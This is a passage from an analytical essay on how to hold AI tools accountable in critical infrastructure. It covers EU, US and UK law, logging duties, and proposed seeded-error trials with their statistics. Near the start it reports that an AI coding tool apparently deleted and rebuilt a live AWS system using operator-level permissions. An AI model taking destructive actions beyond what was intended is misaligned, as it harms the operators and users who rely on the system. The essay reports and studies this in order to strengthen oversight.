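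Both explanations of the December event could be right. Somebody may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have used it in a way that few people would have. The excess access explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why Kiro attempted it. If most experienced engineers with the same access would have repaired the system without deleting anything, the tool made a difference and "coincidence" is misleading. But Amazon has a good case if deleting and rebuilding is routine.

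Outsiders can't tell which account is true. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that AWS never made its internal report on the cause public. Records of the engineers' request, the tool's plan, its permissions and any approval would probably settle the matter. Without those records, readers have to choose between anonymous sources and a company that is defending its own product. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong.

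According to The Decoder, the AI tools had the same permissions as an operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. Amazon has since made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems. This is a sensible correction, but it also suggests that Amazon's explanation of "user error" was incomplete, because the company had let one person's mistake cause the fault.

The argument continued in March, when the Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. It said that a user error had caused that incident and that its own systems should have limited the effects. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that the company's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping". That is a little harsh, since a company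 is entitled to correct a report it believes is false. But both of Amazon's corrections rely on records that only Amazon can see.

### What EU law will require

Amazon could largely decide how much to publish about a spending tracker, but the law may require more where a failure could injure people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out duties that mainly concern systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. An electricity company that buys an AI tool is usually a deployer.

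| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for an electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | The company can't buy a system that has no log |
| 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias | Someone in the control room can reject the system's output |
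| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The vendor can't delete its logs the next day |
| 26 | The deployer does the same, and gives the job of oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | The company needs more than a name on a form |
| 86 | People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation, but not if the system falls under point 2 | The company's customers have no right to an explanation under this article |

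These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties' start date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027.

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act require more than a signature from the person in charge, who must have real authority and be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, however, since warning students about this bias in Skitka's study reduced their errors of commission but not of omission.

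Six months is also short for infrastructure, where an error like the one in PG&E's drawings can go unnoticed for decades. But the Act requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue for much longer. Other laws may also require companies to keep them longer.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, it may hold the most useful logs, much as Fujitsu held the audit store. The Act partly addresses this by letting authorities demand those logs from the provider. A deployer that wants them for its own investigation should secure access in the contract.

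People outside the company and the regulator will see very little. Suppose an AI safety system cuts the power to part of a town to protect the grid. A resident who depends on a ventilator at home could not use Article 86 to ask what part the system played. The Act also requires these systems to be registered nationally instead of in the EU's main database. These exceptions have plausible reasons: most of these systems control equipment and don't make decisions about individuals, and details of how they work could help an attacker. But with these exceptions, the people at risk have to trust the regulator to ask the right questions for them.

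### Does a drafting tool count?

A tool that only drafts documents probably isn't covered, because point 2 covers only safety components in management and operation. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A drafting tool could arguably meet the second part of that definition, since a wrong pressure limit could endanger people. But Recital 55, part of the Act's introduction that helps courts interpret it, describes systems that *directly* protect infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. A drafting tool's effect is indirect, because its draft goes through an engineer and an approver before it affects the tank.

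Even if a court disagreed, Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A vendor could easily claim that drafting is preparatory. Research on automation bias weakens that claim, because a draft that reviewers usually accept is more than preparation. The exemption should therefore depend on how people use the tool, which the vendor may not know when selling it.

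The recital could also exclude some systems that act directly on equipment, because it describes safety components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, this covers an AI alarm that monitors a pump but perhaps not an AI controller that runs it. A court might well avoid such an odd result, but a company planning for 2027 can't be sure. Mondaq (2026), a legal guide for power generators, advises those with European operations or customers to work out whether their systems qualify as high-risk.

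The AI Act might therefore not require a European plant that adopts a tool like Gordian to log what the tool read or wrote. The plant's accountability would then depend on nuclear rules written for manual work.

### Old duties for American power companies

American electricity companies are in a similar position. They must meet mandatory reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision would bring the same enforcement as one caused by a person's decision. But companies already risk substantial penalties for unintentional violations, so blaming the software is unlikely to be much of a defence. In nuclear licensing, 10 CFR 50.9 similarly makes the company answerable for its documents, however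 it produced them.

Some of the older rules would also improve the records of AI. NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to control and assess changes to certain systems connected to the grid. Mondaq warns that this may be difficult when a vendor updates a model frequently. The extra work is useful for accountability because a company that follows the rule has to know when the model changed, which an investigator may later need to find out.

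Other rules give companies a reason to keep logs but don't specify what the logs should contain. If several generators use similar AI models to bid in electricity markets, their bids could become coordinated without anyone intending it, and FERC might suspect manipulation. Mondaq recommends audit trails as a defence. A company that keeps a log to defend itself will naturally record evidence that it behaved well and may have less interest in recording what its engineers chose to ignore.

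After a failure, injured people could sue the vendor over a defective product or the generator for inadequate oversight. If AI was controlling safety-critical systems, they might also argue for strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. Insurance may not cover losses caused by AI, which could leave an injured person with a valid claim against a company that can't pay. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its records, but the case can settle before anyone has explained what happened.

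State utility commissions oversee local electricity, gas and water companies. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. It had asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. The inquiry had not yet produced any rules, and those three topics don't include inspecting power lines or running a control room.

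### The careful and competent driver

None of these EU or American rules requires a company to compare its AI with the people it replaces. British law makes such a comparison for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

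Whether an automated fleet is safe enough depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose drivers as a whole, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, cause 10 serious crashes per billion miles, while careful and competent drivers cause 6. An automated fleet that causes 8 is safer than the average driver but doesn't meet the Act's benchmark of careful and competent drivers.

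The parity standard could borrow this idea and use a careful, competent operator as the comparison, one whose drawings match its pipes and whose engineers fill in the forms. That would require much more of an operator like PG&E than a comparison with its own files. Regulators would have to agree on what a careful operator does, but in nuclear work Appendix B already describes much of it. Critics could object that this is really a higher standard, since a careless operator would have to improve when it introduced AI. That is a fair objection, but the operator should have been keeping those records anyway.

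The Act's benchmark covers safety but not how well anyone must explain a crash. Separately, the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a company that answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because responsibility goes to the organisation that can change the software, not to the nearest human. The company also commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide.

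Much of this is untested, since the government said in 2025 that it planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. It is also easier to compare automated and manual work in driving than in licensing. Police and insurers already count crashes, but nobody has comparable figures for wrong entries in manually written safety documents.

### Blame and learning

Penalties can discourage people from admitting mistakes. *Just accountability structures* (Hirvonen, 2023) reviews safety research on this problem and applies it to automated decisions by public bodies. In a study of railways, a culture of blame made frontline staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and almost all wanted a confidential reporting system. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that trials also oversimplify accidents, which in complex systems usually result from several failures together.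 Companies blame each other too, and a railway director described contractors each saying, in effect, that they were right and the other should have acted. A plant and its AI vendor could easily blame each other in the same way.

Failing to report an error is especially harmful when many sites share it. In the earlier example, fifty plants had the same wrong limit, and each had a 10% chance of noticing it within a year. If a plant that notices the error reports it 80% of the time, the chance that at least one report reaches the other plants is about 98%. If fear of punishment lowers the reporting rate to 10%, that chance falls to about 40%.

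Logs make it less necessary to rely on staff admitting their errors, because a wrong entry is recorded either way. But logs don't record near misses, such as when an engineer almost approves 12 bar and then remembers the footnote. Her report could warn other plants that the footnote is easy to overlook. Staff who expect a log to be used against them may also keep their reasoning out of it, which would make the log tidy but nearly useless.

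Safety researchers' idea of a *just culture* is to protect people who report honest mistakes while still punishing serious misconduct. Hirvonen gives the example of a 2014 EU regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents, under which staff should not suffer for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. In Finland, safety investigations exist to prevent accidents, and the law says they are not for allocating legal liability. The Automated Vehicles Act likewise creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, not to establish blame. Courts and employers can deal with blame separately.

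Finland is a hard case for this approach because its constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and they can face criminal punishment. Its rules on automated decisions, in force since May 2023, require authorities to document how they develop and monitor these systems. Hirvonen sees a risk that the threat of punishment will keep people from talking about mistakes, but finds no real contradiction as long as only the more serious acts are crimes. Clear duties can also protect staff by limiting what others can fairly expect of them.

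American electricity rules encourage companies to disclose violations without a separate reporting channel. According to Mondaq, NERC's penalty guidelines consider whether a company reported its own violation and cooperated with the investigation, and whether management tried to conceal it. These incentives don't protect an engineer who tells her manager about a violation.

Separate channels for AI logs would need rules about who can look up what. A plant could let safety analysts search every log with the names removed. A manager who wanted to see one engineer's entries would first have to explain in writing why they suspected serious misconduct, and the engineer would get the same entries. Removing names would work less well in a small team, where everyone knows who drafted which entry. The plant also could not promise that a court would never order it to hand over the names.

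These protections also shouldn't extend to organisations that hide faults. An engineer who reports her own error helps others avoid it. Nobody would learn anything from protecting conduct like that of the Post Office, which kept defending Horizon's data when people inside it knew, or should have known, that the data could be wrong.

Regulators also don't have to settle blame before they act. Hirvonen, writing about the draft AI Act, suggests that the power to take dangerous systems off the market might do more for safety than fines. If a drafting tool keeps confusing safety limits with operating ranges, a regulator with this power could within days stop fifty plants from using it, even if deciding who was at fault took years.

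## What evidence would show that the standard is met?

A regulator can withdraw a faulty drafting tool from fifty plants only if somebody has noticed the fault. Holding those plants to the parity standard or the higher standard also requires measuring both the AI-assisted process and the manual one, because each standard compares the two. The Gordian trial did not include a manual process for comparison.

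### A number for each component

No regulator has adopted the measures below, although researchers already use some of them for other purposes.

| Component | What to measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Claims that an outsider can reconstruct, and how long it takes | Claims reconstructed ÷ claims sampled; median minutes per claim |
| Reasons | Citations that support their claims | Supporting citations ÷ citations checked |
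| Named responsible person | Agreement between independent assessors on who must answer for a claim | κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E) |
| Outside scrutiny | Planted errors that reviewers catch | Errors caught ÷ errors planted; false alarms per clean document |
| Correction | Time from a challenge to a corrected document | Median days, including challenges that are still open |

To measure the record, an organiser picks claims at random from finished documents and gives them to outsiders, along with the records the plant would give an inspector. For each claim, an outsider has half an hour to find the source and its revision, the steps that led to the claim, and the person who approved it. The organiser needs to know the right answers beforehand, or a confident but mistaken reconstruction would count as a success. Speed matters because in an eight-hour day an inspector can check 160 claims at three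 minutes each, but only 19 at twenty-five minutes each.

Citation support is the easiest part of *reasons* to check. The assessor asks whether the cited page supports the whole claim, so the 12-bar entry fails even though the number is on the page. A tool could raise its score by citing sources only for its safest claims, so the assessor should also count the claims without an adequate citation. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) traces these two measures, citation precision and citation recall, to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark.

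If a tool makes notes on its sources before it drafts, an audit needs to check the notes against the sources and the draft against the notes. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence. Two people audited 120 of its comments. The log supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of the log entries were faithful to the paper being reviewed, and 84.2% of the comments passed both tests. An audit that only compared the comments with the log would have found almost no errors. One common error was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. In critical infrastructure, a tool that made this mistake could easily report a safety limit as an operating limit.

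Software can do some of this checking. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* cites a test in which a version of GPT-3.5, trained to judge whether a source supported a claim, scored only about 80%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably do better. But an AI judge might make the same mistakes as the drafting tool, so people should still judge the claims that matter most to safety. Engineers would have to rate the written justification for claims that no single page can settle.

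For the *named responsible person*, two assessors separately read the file on each claim and say who should answer for it. In the formula, A is the share of claims on which they agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 claims, and each names the signing engineer for 80 claims and her manager for the other 20. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so κ is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement does not rule out a moral crumple zone, because the assessors may agree only by always naming the nearest human. The organiser should also ask the named people to explain their claims, and count how many can.

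Any measure of how quickly the plant corrects errors has to include the challenges it hasn't resolved. Suppose people challenge ten entries, and the plant corrects four within three days but still hasn't corrected the other six after two months. The median is three days or less if only completed corrections are counted, but at least two months if all ten challenges are. The time should also be measured until the plant has corrected every copy of the error. An organiser could test whether it finds them all by planting the same error in several documents and challenging only one.

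### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, an organiser puts known errors into documents, and reviewers from outside the drafting team try to find them. This measures outside scrutiny better than counting inspections does, because it shows how many of the errors reviewers catch. A plant can test its own signatories the same way.

A reviewer who marked every figure as wrong would catch every planted error, so some of the documents have to be clean. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The low number of errors keeps the copies similar to real papers. This probably matters even more with human reviewers, who would soon become suspicious if every page contained a mistake.

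Some of the planted errors should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why omissions are hard to find in legal drafting. A lawyer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a document points to what is missing, so finding it means redoing the work. A test of the pump instruction should therefore delete the higher flow for warm water from some drafts and change 55 to 40 in others.

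Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI review system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into the papers. A 70% catch rate on planted errors therefore probably overstates how many real errors the reviewers would catch. The comparison between the two processes still holds if both rates are overstated equally, but not if the organiser mostly plants errors that suit one process, such as swapped digits, which software can find by comparing the draft with its source. A good way to avoid this is to copy errors from the facilities' own correction records.

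### When reviewers stop disagreeing

Stein warns that, because of learned carelessness, the quality of oversight when an organisation adopts a tool may not predict its quality two years later. He recommends tracking how often reviewers accept the AI's findings or substantively change them, how often and how well they document disagreement, how deeply they verify, and how many planted errors they catch in periodic blind tests.

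He suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of automation bias. But it could also mean that the tool has improved. If reviewers change only entries that are wrong, then

share of entries changed = tool's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch.

Here are two invented explanations of the same fall.

| | January | December, if the tool improved | December, if the reviewers relaxed |
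|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Entries that reviewers change | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong entries that get through | 2% | 0.5% | 8% |

A manager who sees only the third row can't tell whether the number of wrong entries getting through has fallen to a quarter or quadrupled. Planted errors settle this by measuring the second row directly. If reviewers still catch 80% of them in December, the tool's error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. If they catch only 20%, the error rate is still about 10%.

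The other measures need some interpretation too. Software can record how many source pages a reviewer opened but not whether she read them. Reviewers who know that managers want to see disagreement can reword sentences to produce it, which is presumably why Stein counts only substantive changes. Someone has to read a sample of the disagreements to check whether they matter.

### Treating both processes alike

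A comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Lawyers use software to find the documents that a client must hand over in a lawsuit. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examines a case study in which a generative AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents and an established process found 64.4%. In the established process, junior lawyers had to approve each document that older machine-learning software found, while the AI process had no such check. When both processes included the lawyers' check, or neither did, they were essentially equally effective.

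A trial of AI drafting should give the AI-assisted and manual processes the same source files, tasks and stages of human review. The organiser should assign tasks to the two processes at random, because a plant that chose might give the AI its tidiest documents. The trial should also record the hours of everyone involved, including those who review and correct the drafts.

The manual work should be checked as strictly as the AI-assisted work. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* instead scores two AI tools against data that researchers had already extracted from medical papers, and treats the researchers' version as the gold standard. That data was probably good, because two people had extracted it independently. But this method can't reveal an error that both people made, and it would mark a tool wrong for getting that item right. In a plant, a similar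 method would assume that the manual process was perfect, and the errors in PG&E's drawings show why that assumption is unsafe.

Ideally, assessors shouldn't know which process produced a document, in case they favour one. Removing the tool's name isn't enough to ensure this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that non-experts did no better than chance at recognising AI-written articles, while frequent users of ChatGPT were highly accurate. Putting every document into the same template would help, as would asking assessors to guess the process and publishing how often they were right. But assessors reconstructing a claim have to see the records, and a list of retrieved passages would reveal the AI-assisted process. For that measure, the trial has to rely on a fixed answer key and on assessors with nothing to gain from the result.

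The assessors also need written rules about what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) applied four review standards to notes that AI tools had drafted for doctors. Text in the wrong place made up 18.0% of the confirmed errors under a lenient reviewer but 6.7% under a panel. If different assessors judged the two processes by standards that varied this much, the trial's results would partly reflect differences between the assessors.

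Equal access to records is complicated because many of the reasons behind manual work are unwritten. An outsider who gets the complete AI log but only the signed form from the manual process will find the AI-assisted claims easier to reconstruct. The organiser could run the test twice. In the first version, outsiders could read the files and also question the staff of each process for the same length of time. In the second, they would have only the files, as an inspector would in thirty years. The manual process would probably do much better in the first version than in the second.

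Information about the tool can affect how carefully reviewers check its work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another model. In fact, 30% of the briefs were wrong. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs when it was told that 3% were wrong, and in none when it was told the true rate. This is not direct evidence about people, but it is relevant to the "reviewing agent" that the Department of Energy planned for Gordian. In any trial, human and AI reviewers should get the same information they would get in normal use.

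The organiser should repeat the measurements after six months, a year and two years. By then, the loss of skills that Stein warns of could have lowered the manual results too. If manual performance fell from 70% to 55% while the AI-assisted process stayed at 55%, a later comparison would show parity even though both were worse than the original manual process. The plant should therefore keep its original manual results as a second baseline. It could also keep each team on one process throughout the trial, but twenty teams would provide much less independent evidence than twenty thousand separate claims.

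### An invented trial

Suppose that outsiders try to reconstruct 200 claims from each process, and reviewers look for 60 planted errors in each.

| | Manual | AI-assisted | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reconstructed | 140 of 200 (70%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | +22 points | +15 to +29 |
| Planted errors caught | 42 of 60 (70%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | −15 points | −32 to +2 |

The interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the results. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers tested, it is approximately

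(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For the planted errors, the square root is about 0.087, which gives −0.15 ± 0.17.

No trial can show that two processes are exactly equal, so the parity standard needs a margin, the largest shortfall that a regulator would still accept as parity. The regulator should choose it before seeing any results. If the manual process catches 70% of errors and the margin is 5 percentage points, the AI-assisted process could miss 35 errors in every hundred and still meet the standard, while the manual process misses 30. That is a sixth more, which might be too many if the errors concern reactor safety limits.

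To show parity, the whole interval has to lie above −5. The interval for reconstruction easily does, and it also shows a real improvement. The interval for planted errors does not, because the AI-assisted process could be as much as 32 points worse. So the trial does not show parity, and it does not show that the higher standard is met either, since no improvement in the record can make up for weaker scrutiny.

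The trial also doesn't prove that reviewers do worse with AI, because the interval includes zero. A vendor could truthfully announce "no significant difference in error detection", and smaller trials make that result more likely. With six planted errors per process, almost any tool would get it. The organisation introducing the AI should therefore have to show parity, rather than the regulator having to show harm.

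A larger trial could settle the question. Suppose the true catch rate is 70% for both processes, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of showing parity within 5 points. The number of planted errors needed for each process is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,300.

The trial would need about 330 documents for each process, at four errors per document. One plant could hardly manage this, but the 94 American reactors could share the work, at about 14 errors per reactor for each process. The trial could be much smaller if the AI-assisted process is better than the manual one. For example, if it truly catches 75% of errors, about 310 errors per process would be enough.

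This calculation treats each planted error as a separate piece of evidence, but some errors are hard for everyone and some reviewers are better than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) allows for differences between errors by grouping its results by error. The formula for correlated errors at fifty plants can account for differences between reviewers. If each reviewer looks for 20 errors and the results for any one reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, to nearly 2,600. Ignoring such groups makes the results look more certain than they are. In Lijo's simulation of a trial with 16 workers, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time.

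Showing parity on all five components is harder still. If a process truly matches the manual one on every component and has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,260 planted errors per process, even without any correlation, and larger samples for the other measures. A regulator might reasonably accept wider margins on some components to keep the trial affordable, provided it says so in advance.

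### Gaming, secrecy and rare disasters

People who know how a regulator will measure them can raise their scores without improving their work. A plant could raise its reconstruction rate by filling documents with trivial claims. If outsiders can reconstruct all of 150 trivial claims but only 30 of 50 important ones, the plant scores 90% overall but only 60% on the important claims. It could also shorten its correction times by refusing to register difficult challenges. Citations are easy to game too if assessors, unlike Onweller and colleagues, check only that the links work and the pages are relevant.

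The best protection against gaming is to keep the plant from choosing what the test covers. An outside organiser can draw the sample, report safety-significant claims separately, submit some of the challenges and keep the planted errors secret. Gaming is still possible, because a plant that knows a test is due in March can tell its reviewers to be unusually careful that month.

Detailed records also create risks. A log that records how a plant controls its pumps, and which of its limits rest on weak calculations, would be useful to an attacker. The log also records how each engineer works. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of full text where possible, removing sensitive details, and tracking who views the logs. They also warn against using audit trails as an excuse for surveillance of workers.

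These precautions can reduce accountability. Suppose that outsiders reconstruct 184 of the 200 claims from the full log but only 130 from a version with the passages removed. The removal has then erased the whole gain over the manual files, from which they reconstructed 140. The organiser should therefore test the version that a real inspector would see. A plant that considers the full log too sensitive to send out could let inspectors read it on site.

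It is hardest to show that the standard is met for rare disasters. According to Lijo, an auditor needs about 3/q audits with no failures to be 95% confident that an error rate is below q. Showing that fewer than one document in 10,000 contains a catastrophic error would therefore take about 30,000 audited documents with no such errors. If the industry wrote 1,000 such documents a year, that would take thirty years, and the model would change many times during that period.

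*From Process to Evidence* objects more generally that a judgement about one generated document doesn't carry over to the next, because each is a particular piece of writing. This is right about single documents. A process that catches 70% of planted errors may have missed the only serious one in the chapter an inspector is reviewing, so the inspector still has to read it. But the standards compare processes, and an average over many documents is the right kind of evidence for that.

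A plant can also rehearse the investigation that would follow a disaster. An organiser could announce an imaginary tank rupture and ask investigators to find out from the real files who approved the pressure limit, why, and which other plants use it. If someone had tried this with Line 132 in 2009 and asked where a short section of pipe had come from, PG&E probably couldn't have answered. A rehearsal can show whether anyone could explain a rupture, though not that a rupture is unlikely.

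### What studies have compared so far

No published study seems to have made this comparison for critical infrastructure. The nearest is a randomised trial in social science. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published article, find errors in its code or data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let it lead.

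Of the 33 teams without AI, 31 reproduced the results, as did 32 of the 35 AI-assisted teams. But the teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors and the AI-assisted teams only 0.74, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The errors were real mistakes rather than planted ones, and the organisers already knew about them but had kept them secret.

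The two groups had similar reproduction rates, 94% and 91%, but a simple interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +10 points, so even this result wouldn't show parity within 5 points. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Participants also received co-authorship however well they did, whereas an engineer who signs a safety document has more to lose. The trial is therefore more useful as a model for how to run a comparison than as a guide to what one would find today. It also didn't test whether outsiders could reconstruct how each team had worked, although it could have, because the AI-assisted teams handed over their ChatGPT conversations.

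*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from court work. It tested an assistant for people who check the paperwork in debt cases, such as whether the documents support the balance claimed. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. This work resembles checking a licence application more than diagnosis does, because the answers are in the documents. The result suggests that AI assistance doesn't have to weaken checking, at least where people can compare each answer with a source.

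Studies closer to engineering tend to omit either the AI-assisted process or the manual one. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) compares models with human reviewers of technical standards. On its strictest measure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.22 and people scored 0.85, but the model worked alone, so the result doesn't show how people would do with its help. In safety engineering, *The Competence Shadow* (2026) describes a surge of studies showing that language models can produce standard safety documents, and asks whether an AI draft helps an engineer find hazards or confines her to the draft's framing of them. A trial using drafts with deliberate omissions could answer that question.

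Railway signalling may provide some figures soon. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a system for checking data used in European train control, in which a language model drafts formal rules and people review them. The project plans to publish how many drafts the reviewers accepted, rejected or reworked, and how long the work took. These figures are close to Stein's measures and would be valuable, but the planned results don't include a comparison with rules that people wrote without the model.

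### Measuring dependence on AI

The research organisation RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a related question, how to monitor AI's effect on the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a framework that will have indicators for how much a sector uses and depends on AI, what makes that dependence fragile, and how well developed the safeguards are. The sources of fragility could include reliance on a few vendors, loss of staff skills, reduced transparency and failures that spread between connected systems.

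The project studies energy and water in detail and also analyses food and telecommunications. Its methods include interviews, surveys, workshops with operators and regulators, and scenarios of future risks. It fits AISI's wider aim of developing data collection and risk indicators that can track such problems as AI spreads.

The project's description mentions no comparison with manual processes, so its indicators won't show whether either standard is met. A water company could have mature safeguards and still keep worse records than it did before it adopted AI. The project could still help someone design a trial. There is little information about where operators use AI, and anyone testing whether fifty sites share the same mistake first has to know which sites share the same tool. Interviews and surveys are less reliable for measuring loss of skills, because people may not notice how much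 they have stopped checking, so the framework would benefit from planting errors to see whether staff catch them.
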